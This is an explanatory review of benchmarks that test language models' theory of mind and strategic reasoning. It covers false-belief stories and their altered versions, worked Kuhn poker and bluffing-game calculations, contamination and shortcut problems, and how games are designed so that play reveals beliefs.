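# Game-based benchmarks for theory of mind and strategic reasoning in language models

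## What do these benchmarks measure, and how can a game measure it?

A game-based benchmark for theory of mind scores a language model on how well it plays a game against other players. Each player knows something that the others do not, such as a card or a secret role, and playing well can depend on working out what the others know from what they do. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a model forms usable estimates of the hidden information and whether it bases its moves on them.

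These benchmarks test two abilities that researchers often conflate. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and intentions to others and to use these to predict or influence what they do. Strategic reasoning is choosing actions when the result also depends on what other agents choose.

### Where the tests come from

The phrase "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions. They showed a chimpanzee videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and the animal consistently picked the photograph of the solution. But as Bloom and German (2000) explain, an observer can predict behaviour without understanding beliefs. Anyone who knows where the food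 is can usually guess where a hungry person will go. Psychologists therefore turned to cases where a belief is false. In a story that Wimmer and Perner devised in 1983, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. When asked where Maxi will look, four- and five-year-olds often choose the cupboard, while most three-year-olds choose the drawer. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found the same shift, from below chance to above it, across countries and versions of the task. The simplified version by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, became the standard one and is known as the Sally–Anne task.

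AlphaZero, the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, and CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, were specialized game-playing programs. Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) point out in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* that such a program would have needed retraining if the rules changed. CICERO did contain a language model, but used it mainly to put a separate strategic planner's plans into words. General language models can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing without retraining. Researchers first tested them on the false-belief stories used with children. GPT-4 solved 75% of one set of these tasks, though small changes to the stories often made models fail. Researchers then had models compete in games. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games, and in *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026)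 had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches of card games that a program had invented.

### What "functional" means

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) says an agent has functional theory of mind when its behaviour is consistent with holding models of what other agents know and want, updating those models from what it observes, and using them to make decisions. The mechanism behind the behaviour does not matter. A behavioural test cannot settle whether a model has a mind, and most designers of these games do not try to. Pechon-Elkins and Chun make no claim about inner experience or about social life outside the structured games they study.

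*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for leaving the mechanism open. A system might predict another agent perfectly by tracking some quantity that always moves together with the agent's real motives, without representing the motives themselves, and for most practical purposes the difference would not matter. But "consistent with" is a weak standard, because a crude rule of thumb can also produce behaviour that looks like belief-tracking. A good test therefore has to include situations in which belief-tracking and the rule lead to different moves.

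"Belief" also has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use it as game theorists do, to mean a probability distribution over hidden facts of the game, such as an opponent's card or way of playing. They note that this may differ from what philosophers of mind mean by it. The narrower sense is practical because the experimenter knows the true card and can often calculate what a player ought to believe about it.

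Strategic reasoning does not require hidden facts. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had models play the "beauty contest", in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the pick closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, should pick about 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that far should pick about 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. On average, models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, went at least one or two of these steps further than the standard models of the time. Players must guess how deeply others think, but no player has hidden information, and a single round offers no earlier behaviour to learn from. In the Maxi story, by contrast, a child must attribute a belief to Maxi but has no move to choose and nothing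 to win.

The 2025 paper *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* treats theory of mind as modelling what others believe and intend, and strategic decision-making as using that model to calculate the best action. A card game with hidden hands uses both abilities, and a single decision can illustrate both.

### One decision in Kuhn poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduced poker to three cards, now described as a jack, a queen and a king, at a time when the real game was too large to analyse completely. Two players each put in an ante of 1 chip and draw a card, leaving the third face down. The first player may bet 1 chip or pass. A player who faces a bet can match it (call) or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

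Suppose you hold the queen, and the opponent moves first and bets. The opponent's card is private information, meaning that one player knows it and another does not. It must be the jack or the king, and the two were equally likely before the bet. Your queen beats the jack and loses to the king, so whether you should call depends on which card the opponent holds.

The bet is a signal: an observable action whose probability depends on the sender's private information. How much it tells you depends on the opponent's habits. Someone who bet every jack and every king would give nothing away. Say instead that this opponent bets every king but only one jack in three, the bet with the jack being a bluff. Out of six typical hands in which you hold the queen, the opponent has the king three times and bets all three, and has the jack three times and bets once. That makes four bets, one of them with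 a jack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(jack | bet) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4

This revision from one half to one quarter is a belief update. To turn it into a choice you need the stakes. The pot holds two antes and the opponent's bet, 3 chips in all, and calling costs 1 more. Your own ante is gone whether you call or fold, so folding counts as zero. Calling wins 3 chips a quarter of the time and loses 1 chip three quarters of the time:

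1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0

Against this opponent, calling and folding are worth the same. A small change in the opponent's betting habits makes one better than the other. If the opponent bets every king and a share *b* of jacks, the chance that a bet comes from a jack is *b*/(1 + *b*), and calling is worth (3*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*) chips.

| Share of jacks the opponent bets | Chance of a jack after a bet | Value of calling, in chips | Best response |
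|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | Fold |
| One in five | 1/6 | −1/3 | Fold |
| One in three | 1/4 | 0 | Either |
| One in two | 1/3 | +1/3 | Call |
| All | 1/2 | +1 | Call |

The last column lists the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A player who chooses any other action gives up some expected payoff, which game theorists call regret. For instance, folding to an opponent who bluffs with half of all jacks gives up a third of a chip on average.

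In the break-even row, the opponent bluffs with one jack in three, and you gain nothing by changing how often you call. An opponent who passes with the jack loses the 1-chip ante, while a bluff wins 1 chip if you fold and loses 2 if you call. If you call with every king and one queen in three, you call two-thirds of the time overall, so a bluff's average result is 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, the same as passing. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies with that property is called an equilibrium. Kuhn showed that the second player has only one optimal strategy, while the first has a family of them, in which the player bets with the jack one-third as often as with the king. At equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Finding an equilibrium in larger games requires special algorithms.

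The arithmetic of calling is the same against every opponent, but the bluffing rate varies, and a player has to estimate it from past hands or from general expectations about how others play. Inferring how a particular opponent plays and adjusting to it is called opponent modelling. It can win more than the equilibrium strategy, which protects against every opponent but doesn't take full advantage of a weak one. *Skill Issue* (2026), which compares how models play in different languages, gives an example. Google's Gemma bet at least 92.2% of its kings in every language tested and almost never bluffed. If you hold the queen, Gemma must have the jack or the king, and a bet almost always means the king. A player who noticed this would fold every queen when Gemma bet, while an equilibrium player would still call with a third of them and lose a chip almost every time.

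### When belief and action come apart

A player can misjudge the chance of a jack and then act sensibly on the wrong figure, or get the chance right and then make a call that it does not justify. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, therefore score the estimate and the move separately in Kuhn poker and four other games. They compare the model's stated probabilities with the Bayesian answer for an opponent who plays an equilibrium, and its move with the best response to those stated probabilities. A win rate cannot separate these two errors, and it also depends on luck. Calling with a queen against the opponent in the table who bluffs one jack in five is a mistake, but it still wins one time in six.

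The clearest example of a model failing to use its correct predictions comes from an even simpler game, Rock, Paper, Scissors. Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds against an opponent who made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time when asked, but its own play fell short of the best response by 0.971 points per round. Random play would fall short by 1 point. A simple program that counted past moves predicted about as well and fell short by only 0.083 points. Playing the three moves equally often is the equilibrium strategy and makes sense against an unknown opponent, but it ignores the evidence when an opponent has played Rock fifty times in a row.

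Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them *functional* theory of mind. Their use of "functional" is narrower than Pechon-Elkins and Chun's, but both definitions require the player's model of the other agent to affect what the player does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same split as a gap between knowing and doing, and reports the criticism that the great majority of theory-of-mind benchmarks test only the literal kind. Llama 2 is an old model, so its near-random play is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment still matters for test design because it shows that a model can score highly on prediction without playing sensibly.

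### Three ways of knowing the answer already

A language model's training data may contain test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Memorisation is answering by recalling a stored solution instead of working it out. Contamination makes memorisation possible but doesn't prove that it happened. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact duplicates from items that reappear with changed wording or punctuation. They count both as contamination, but acknowledge that the reworded kind is disputed because it is hard to tell whether a model that answers a paraphrase is remembering or reasoning. Contamination can also come from outside the test's own files. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists translations, blog posts, teaching materials and published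 solutions that keep a problem's structure.

For games, it helps to separate three kinds of prior knowledge. The simplest is remembering a specific test item. A model that has read the Maxi story hundreds of times can answer "the cupboard" without considering what Maxi saw. Static question sets, which are fixed lists of questions with stored answers, are especially vulnerable to this.

A model can also recall a game's known solution. Kuhn's strategy has been in print for decades, and "bluff with one jack in three" is short enough to remember. A model could apply it to a deal, prompt and opponent that appear nowhere in its training data, so a search for duplicated test items would not detect the recall. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of language-model benchmarks, warns more generally that memorising partial answers or closely related information can undermine a result just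 as a leaked question can.

Changing the stakes exposes a model that is only reciting the well-known solution. Kuhn also solved the game for other sizes of ante and bet. If each ante is 2 chips and the bet stays at 1, a caller risks 1 chip to win 5, and the correct rate of bluffing with a jack falls from one in three to one in five. A player who still bluffed one time in three would bluff too often, and an opponent with the queen could make half a chip on average from every call. When the bet is twice the ante, the solution includes no bluffing.

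Applying general strategic knowledge to a new case does not spoil a test of reasoning, whereas recalling an item or a game's solution does. Examples of general knowledge are that players bet strong hands more often than weak ones, that a bluff works only if the other player sometimes folds, and that a player should weigh the amount needed to call against the pot. People use such knowledge when they play an unfamiliar card game, and nobody would call it cheating. Shadarevian and colleagues take the same view of the games their program generates. A new game rules out a memorised solution, but they do not intend it to rule out the transfer of general knowledge, which they want to measure.

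There is no sharp line between a known solution and general knowledge. A model might have learned the general formula for bluffing, which compares the bet with the size of the pot, and would then pass the changed-stakes version of Kuhn poker without thinking about its opponent. Whether that counts as recall depends on how much the new game differs from those where the formula holds. Success in a game with new rules is stronger evidence of reasoning than success in an old game with new numbers, but it is weaker evidence if the old formula still gives the right move.

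## Why do fixed sets of questions fall short?

A small change to a familiar false-belief story can reverse its answer. The usual Sally–Anne story runs roughly like this:

> Sally drops her marble into a basket and goes out. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for the marble?

The answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Now make both containers transparent:

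> Sally drops her marble into a glass basket and goes out. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a clear plastic box. Sally comes back and looks around the room. Where will she look for the marble?

In the standard Sally–Anne story, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away, so Sally will look in the basket. If the story is altered slightly so that Sally can see the marble in the box, she will look there instead. A model that has learned to answer "the basket" to every Sally–Anne story will get the altered version wrong. In 2023, researchers used altered stories of this kind to dispute a claim that language models had acquired theory of mind.

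### The dispute over false-belief stories

The claim came from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). The version published in 2024 gives results for eleven models on 40 tasks. Each task has a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The oldest models solved none, two versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

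In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of Kosinski's stories and changed details that should have changed the answer. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. When Ullman replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one, the model still gave a 94% probability that John thinks the cat is in the chest. In the other story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate when the bag was see-through, when Sam couldn't read, and even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Most tellingly, when Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had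 moved the cat himself.

According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kinds of changes to the whole set. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.) GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of the original questions about moved objects but none of those with transparent containers. An older model, davinci-002, answered two-thirds of the transparent-container questions correctly. The percentages are rough because there were only 73 moved-object questions across all the variants, but GPT-4's drop is too large to be due to sampling chance.

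Ullman argues that such failures can matter more than a high average score. He compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. The machine would score 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has not learned to multiply. Kosinski had argued that anyone who accepts these tests for children must accept them for machines too. Ullman disagrees, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) use the mirror test to explain why in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. An animal passes this test by touching a mark on its own forehead, which shows that it recognises its reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but nobody would have to conclude that the robot recognises itself or that the test is useless for animals.

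The failures can be read more charitably. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps and found that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, many of the errors disappeared once the story spelled this out. Such errors show a gap in a model's knowledge of transparent containers and are weak evidence about whether it can represent beliefs. Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on the altered stories, though their performance drops less than the models' does. A gap in knowledge about transparency cannot explain errors on the question about Mark, which doesn't require that knowledge.

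### Easy stories and hard ones

Recent language models can pass simple tests of false belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested models on short stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. The models had to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes in 60 stories each, and three open models with only about 7 billion parameters also solved the task. When almost every model passes a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, a problem researchers call saturation.

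In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried to get around saturation by using a wider variety of tasks. They tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025 on 8,513 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 task types mostly adapted from psychology. Llama 2 models scored around 50%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. On task types from earlier benchmarks, most questions had an average score between 90% and 100%, even with the weak older models included. Scores on the newly added types varied much more. GPT-5.1 got 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which children master early and which tests whether someone who has seen a thing knows about it.

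The models did worst at working out what a scene looks like from someone else's position, with a median score of about 20%. Every question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and a score below that suggests a systematic mistake. But Tong and colleagues told the models to reply with a letter straight away, and models that can reason first might do much better. GPT-5.1's score also warrants some caution because that model drafted most of the stories, though human annotators then checked them.

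Longer stories are still difficult for models. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA has questions about what a person moving around a home believes or is looking for, MuMa-ToM adds a second person and conversation, and FanToM uses group conversations that people join and leave. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.4% on MMToM-QA (humans scored 82.5%), 58.6% on MuMa-ToM (humans 93.5%) and 40.5% on FanToM (humans 87.5%). The newest models in any of these studies date from late 2025, so current models probably do better.

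### Contamination

Like the Maxi story, Sally–Anne stories may have appeared in a model's training data, and outsiders usually can't check. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, although the company did acknowledge that the data included test items from BIG-bench, a large public collection of benchmarks. They also noticed that models scored best on the oldest datasets. This may be because models have had more chances to train on those datasets, or because researchers write harder tests as models improve.

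Writing new stories partly solves the problem of memorization. Keller and Eisenmann report that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote Kosinski's 40 tasks by hand so that models could not recall them. *ToMBench* (2024) also used items written from scratch, and GPT-4 still beat people on the false-belief questions, though it trailed them by about 10 points overall. Remembered wording therefore cannot explain all of the models' success, but remembered plots might, because a new story about a moved object usually has the same plot as the old ones.

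Altered stories can also stop working as tests. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which researchers publish examples that a model gets wrong, developers train the model on them, and the model then passes without working any differently. They compare this to a program that stores the answer to every multiplication it gets wrong, so that its score keeps rising although it never learns to multiply. A company may also train on the questions that researchers send to its model, so even an unpublished question may be new to the model only the first time it is used. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models whose weights stay fixed. This solves the problem for those models, but leaves out the closed ones that many people most want to evaluate.

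### Shortcuts in the wording

A model can answer a question about an unfamiliar story correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may predict Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens.

Steele and colleagues measured two even simpler shortcuts. One is to copy whatever colour the story mentions. On questions about what one person thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the story contained only one colour but 28% when it contained two, where picking one of the two at random would give 50%. The other shortcut is to name the colour mentioned last. One small model got 87% on the story about Carol and the cup, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last, a difference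 that an overall average would have hidden.

Wording can also make a model look worse than it is. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a computer engineer finds a mislabelled hard drive, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. The narrator introduces the label with "yet, confusingly", which hints that somebody is about to be confused. Someone watching the scene could ignore the label, but a reader expects a story to mention things for a reason. Even spacing can matter. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 failed two questions about the transparent popcorn bag, but later found that one of the failures disappeared when he removed an accidental double space.

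Test designers can block some shortcuts by pairing stories that have opposite answers and giving credit only when a model gets every version right. Kosinski's original set contained only false-belief stories, so a model could do well by always naming the place the object had been moved from. His published scoring also requires correct answers on true-belief stories, so a model following that rule would get no credit. But pairing blocks only the shortcuts that the designer has thought of.

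### Reading about people instead of dealing with them

In all of these tests, the model reads about other people but never interacts with them. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls these "passive benchmarks". *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts stories, which the model follows as an onlooker, with economic games, in which it takes part and often has to outplay someone.

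In a fixed false-belief question, a character such as Sally has no reason to mislead the model and does not change her behavior in response to its answers. A poker player whose bluffs keep getting called, however, may stop bluffing, so an estimate of how often that player bluffs that was right ten hands ago can become wrong. Tong and colleagues concede that their single-turn scenes cannot reproduce this kind of updating.

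A question also gives a hint, because anyone asked where Sally will look can tell that Sally's knowledge matters. In a card game, a player has to think unprompted about what a bet reveals about the bettor's hand. People readily attribute goals to others, even to triangles moving in a short film, but Hu and colleagues observe that language models have often needed a prompt to do anything similar. A model may also fail to act on a correct answer, as Llama 2 did in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Similarly, Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could follow the beliefs of characters in stories but had trouble choosing an action that fitted those beliefs.

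### Belief reasoning or bookkeeping?

A long story can defeat a model for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. The model may misread who is in the room, which is a parsing error, or lose count of where things are after many moves, which is a failure of state tracking. Yi and colleagues built PDDL-Mind to separate these errors from mistaken inferences about beliefs. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a notation for stating which actions are possible and what each one changes. The method works as follows:

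1. The researchers write one set of rules for all stories. It covers people, objects, places and utterances, and a few actions such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. To grab an object, for example, a person must be where the object is, and afterwards the person is holding it and has seen it.
2. A language model converts the opening of the story into a list of facts. In one MMToM-QA story, Karen is in a kitchen with a fridge and a microwave, and there is a bag of chips in the microwave.
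3. The model converts the rest of the story into a list of actions. Karen opens and closes the fridge, then opens and closes the microwave.
4. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order and skips any that the rules do not allow. After each one, it lists what every person has seen and heard so far. When Karen opens the microwave, the chips appear on her list.
5. The language model reads these lists and answers the question, which here is whether Karen has been trying to get the chips or a remote control.

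Yi and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. In one, the model had to write the rules itself. In the other, it converted the story using the researchers' rules but did not receive the program's checked record of what happened. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in each case.

| What GPT-4o works from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% |
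| PDDL-Mind with rules the model wrote | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| PDDL-Mind without the checked record | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Full PDDL-Mind | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| *Human accuracy* | 82.5% | 93.5% |

With an external state tracker, GPT-4o's score on FanToM rose from 45.3% to 78.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained between 21 and 39 points on the three benchmarks. Yi and colleagues conclude that if a tracker nearly solves a benchmark, the benchmark may mainly test parsing and state tracking. Questions that a model still gets wrong when given a correct record are better evidence about its belief reasoning.

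Their argument about why these stories are hard is convincing, but bookkeeping and belief reasoning are not as separate as they sound. The program tracks objects, but it also records what each person has seen and heard. Working that out is a large part of theory of mind, and in a Sally–Anne story such a record would nearly give away the answer. The gains on MMToM-QA were also uneven. With help, GPT-4o's score rose from 85.3% to 91.0% on belief questions and from 43.5% to 85.7% on questions about people's goals. Most of the improvement on that benchmark therefore had little to do with beliefs about where things are.

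GPT-4o also still made reasoning errors. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of its failures with the full method and traced 13 to a wrong or incomplete record. In the other 27, the record was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion. In Karen's story, which is one of the 27, she saw the chips and left them there, so she was probably looking for something else, but GPT-4o answered that she wanted the chips.

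### Why generating the questions is not a full cure

One way to deal with leaked questions is to have a program write new ones, as ToMi (2019) does with templates. In its stories, people enter and leave rooms, somebody moves an object, and the program inserts random distracting sentences. The questions cover where the object was at first, where it is now, where each person will look, and where one person thinks another will look. Earlier generated tests had regularities that a model could exploit, so ToMi mixes the story types more evenly to remove them. The variety made the questions harder for GPT-4. When Shapira and colleagues rewrote ToMi questions in the same fill-in-the-blank form as Kosinski's, GPT-4 scored 52% on them, excluding questions about beliefs about beliefs, compared with 87% on Kosinski's stories.

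But changing the names and objects in a story does not change how to solve it. In one ToMi story, the boots are in the bathtub when Jackson leaves, and Chloe then moves them to the pantry. You can predict where Jackson will look with a simple rule, which is to remember where the object was when he was last in the room. The same rule works for thousands of similar stories, and a model can learn it from examples without seeing the test items. The rule fails if Chloe phones Jackson to tell him about the move. Stories that follow the templates cannot distinguish a model that uses this rule from one with a broader understanding of what people know. Earlier studies cited by Yi and colleagues found that models that reason step by step score close to the maximum on several of these older, templated datasets.

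BigToM, from 2023, has a language model fill in the template, which produces more natural stories. Each story follows a causal chain from what a person wants and sees to what they believe and do. Each question requires inferring one part of the chain from another, such as a person's belief from what they saw. The situations vary far more than ToMi's, but the chain stays the same. Yi and colleagues now regard BigToM as saturated, with GPT-4o at 82% and Gemini 2.0 at 86%, although those scores still leave room for improvement.

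ExploreToM, a later generator, searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong. This keeps the test difficult, but a story can be difficult because it contains many movements to follow, which is the problem PDDL-Mind exposes. A generated test can also contain fewer distinct items than its size suggests. For CogToM's spatial task, the language model could not produce usable new examples, so Tong and colleagues took five groups of examples and had a script replace the nouns. A model that misunderstands one of those layouts will get every copy of it wrong.

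### What question sets do well

One advantage of fixed questions is that they are quick to run. A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one letter, and a program can mark it instantly. This let Tong and colleagues ask each of 22 models every question five times, with the options in different orders, so that a preference for option A would not distort the results.

Fixed sets of questions are also easier to control than games. An experimenter can change whether Sally sees the marble move and keep the rest of the story the same, so a change in the answer must come from that one fact. Hu and colleagues recommend BigToM because its causal design lets researchers vary a person's observations, goals or beliefs separately. In a game, dealing a player a different card also changes which moves are sensible and how the opponent responds, and after a few turns the two games may have little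 in common.

A short story can also test one ability at a time. Hu and colleagues warn about "auxiliary demands", meaning whatever a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Children have passed simplified false-belief tasks at ages when they fail the standard ones, which suggests that the standard versions were partly testing something else. The warning concerns stories that become more complicated as researchers try to challenge better models, but it applies at least as much to games. A poker player has to learn the rules, remember the betting and weigh the cost of a call against the pot. A model that plays badly may have failed at any of these, and recasting a false-belief task as a game would add similar demands.

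Psychologists have spent decades refining these stories and collecting people's answers to them. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on tests that included false beliefs, irony and faux pas. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs but struggled to recognise faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested it could make the necessary inference but gave overly cautious, noncommittal answers. Human scores also matter for altered stories, on which researchers had assumed people would make no mistakes.

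Short, matched stories also let researchers study a model's internal activity. Steele and colleagues used two stories that differed in the colour a character believed a cup to be. They copied a small part of the model's internal activity from the "red" story into the "blue" one just as the model was about to answer, and its answer changed from blue to red. The experiment requires two texts that differ only in one belief, which is easy to arrange in a two-sentence story but very hard in the middle of a long game.

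## What must a game contain for play to reveal beliefs about others?

For play to reveal what players believe about each other, the rules and payoffs must make good play depend on those beliefs. Secret cards alone don't ensure this. If an opponent behaves the same way with every card, you can't learn which one they hold by watching. If one move is best against every card, you can choose it without thinking about the opponent.

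Pechon-Elkins and Chun set five requirements for the games in their framework:

- A program generates the starting conditions, so memorised answers don't help.
- Players can observe signals that allow them to update their beliefs.
- The incentives involve trade-offs, so no move is always best.
- The program draws each player's private information independently, which keeps the roles equal.
- Each game has a known equilibrium that researchers can compare play with.

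One of their games, Strategic Claim, is a bluffing game. In each of ten rounds, two players receive secret numbers from 1 to 6. Each player claims a number at least as high as their own and, at the same time, sets a threshold from 1 to 7. They challenge any claim that reaches their threshold, so a threshold of 7 means never challenging. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim is honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

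New numbers each round prevent a model from reusing an earlier answer, but it could still recall a strategy for the whole game, as it could in Kuhn poker.

Because the program draws both numbers independently from the same range, a player who holds a 2 learns nothing about the opponent's number, and neither player gets better numbers on average. Pechon-Elkins and Chun attribute this fairness to the independent draws, but it depends just as much on the shared range. If one player drew from 1 to 6 and the other from 3 to 8, the draws would still be independent, but the second player would win more often without being any better at reading the opponent. Beliefs can also matter when draws are not independent, as in Kuhn poker, where a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent does not. Kuhn poker favours the second player, but researchers can correct for this by having each model play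 both sides.

A known equilibrium gives researchers a standard for judging play. Without a standard, they might find that a model bluffs half the time but be unable to tell whether that is too often. If researchers program the opponent, they can instead calculate the best response to it.

### Signals that carry information

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) describes the standard model of a signalling game. A sender with a hidden type chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. In Strategic Claim, each player has both roles. The secret number is the type, the claim is the signal, and the challenge is the action. The receiver updates their belief about the type by Bayes' rule, as the player with the queen did in Kuhn poker, so a signal can change that belief only if some types are more likely to send it than others.

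Suppose your opponent claims to have a 6. Before the claim, the chance of a 6 was one in six. Your belief now should depend on which numbers this opponent would claim are a 6. If *p* is the chance that the claim is a bluff, challenging it earns you an average of 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2 points.

| When the opponent claims 6 | Chance of a real 6 after the claim | Value of challenging, in points |
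|---|---|---|
| Only with a 6 | 1 | −2 |
| With a 1 or a 6 | 1/2 | +1 |
| With every number | 1/6 | +3 |

The claim is informative in the first two rows. In the second, two equally likely numbers lead to a claim of 6, so hearing that claim raises the chance of a real 6 from one in six to one in two. In the last row, every number leads to the same claim, which game theorists call pooling, so the chance stays at one in six.

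Challenging is most profitable in the last row, even though the claim there carries no information. The claim is a bluff for five of the six possible numbers, and the player can know this before the opponent speaks. A correct challenge against this opponent therefore shows at most that the player knows the opponent's habits. A test of whether a player updates beliefs needs opponents whose claims vary with their numbers.

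Bayes' rule gives no answer when an opponent does something that their strategy never produces. If someone who supposedly always claims 6 claims 3, the formula requires dividing by zero. The standard theory then allows any belief, so a test should not mark a belief as wrong without a further assumption about how players make mistakes.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also included an auction as a control, meant to test strategic skill without letting players learn about their opponent. In each of ten rounds, two players learn what an item is worth to them and submit secret bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. The players never see each other's bids, valuations or earnings, so they can reason about what a typical opponent would bid but cannot revise that estimate from experience.

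### Beliefs that change the best move

An informative signal is useless for testing if the player should make the same move regardless. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's version, both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. In a single round, if your partner will cooperate with probability *p*, defecting earns 4*p* + 1 on average and cooperating earns 3*p*. Defecting is therefore better by *p* + 1 points, which is positive for every value of *p*. A player who is certain the partner will cooperate and one who is certain the partner will defect should both defect, so their moves don't reveal which belief they hold. Repeating the game changes this because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds.

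In Strategic Claim, the best move depends on the player's belief, because challenging is worthwhile only if the chance of a bluff is above one in three. But a challenge shows only that the player's estimate is probably above one in three, not whether it is 40% or 90%. Researchers could learn more by varying the stakes. For example, if a false accusation lost the challenger 4 points instead of 2, the break-even chance would rise to one in two. The threshold rule also limits what players can express. Someone who distrusts claims of 5 but believes claims of 6 cannot challenge only the claims of 5.

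Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a persuasion game that the persuader can't win by saying nothing or by revealing everything. The persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In an example about AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A, but the target starts out preferring C. The target likes fast development and doesn't know that A would speed it up or that C would weaken safety. Learning these two facts would persuade the target to choose A, but if it also learned about B's advantages, it would choose B. The researchers used a program to find payoffs with this structure, so that a persuader has to choose facts that suit the target's values and knowledge.

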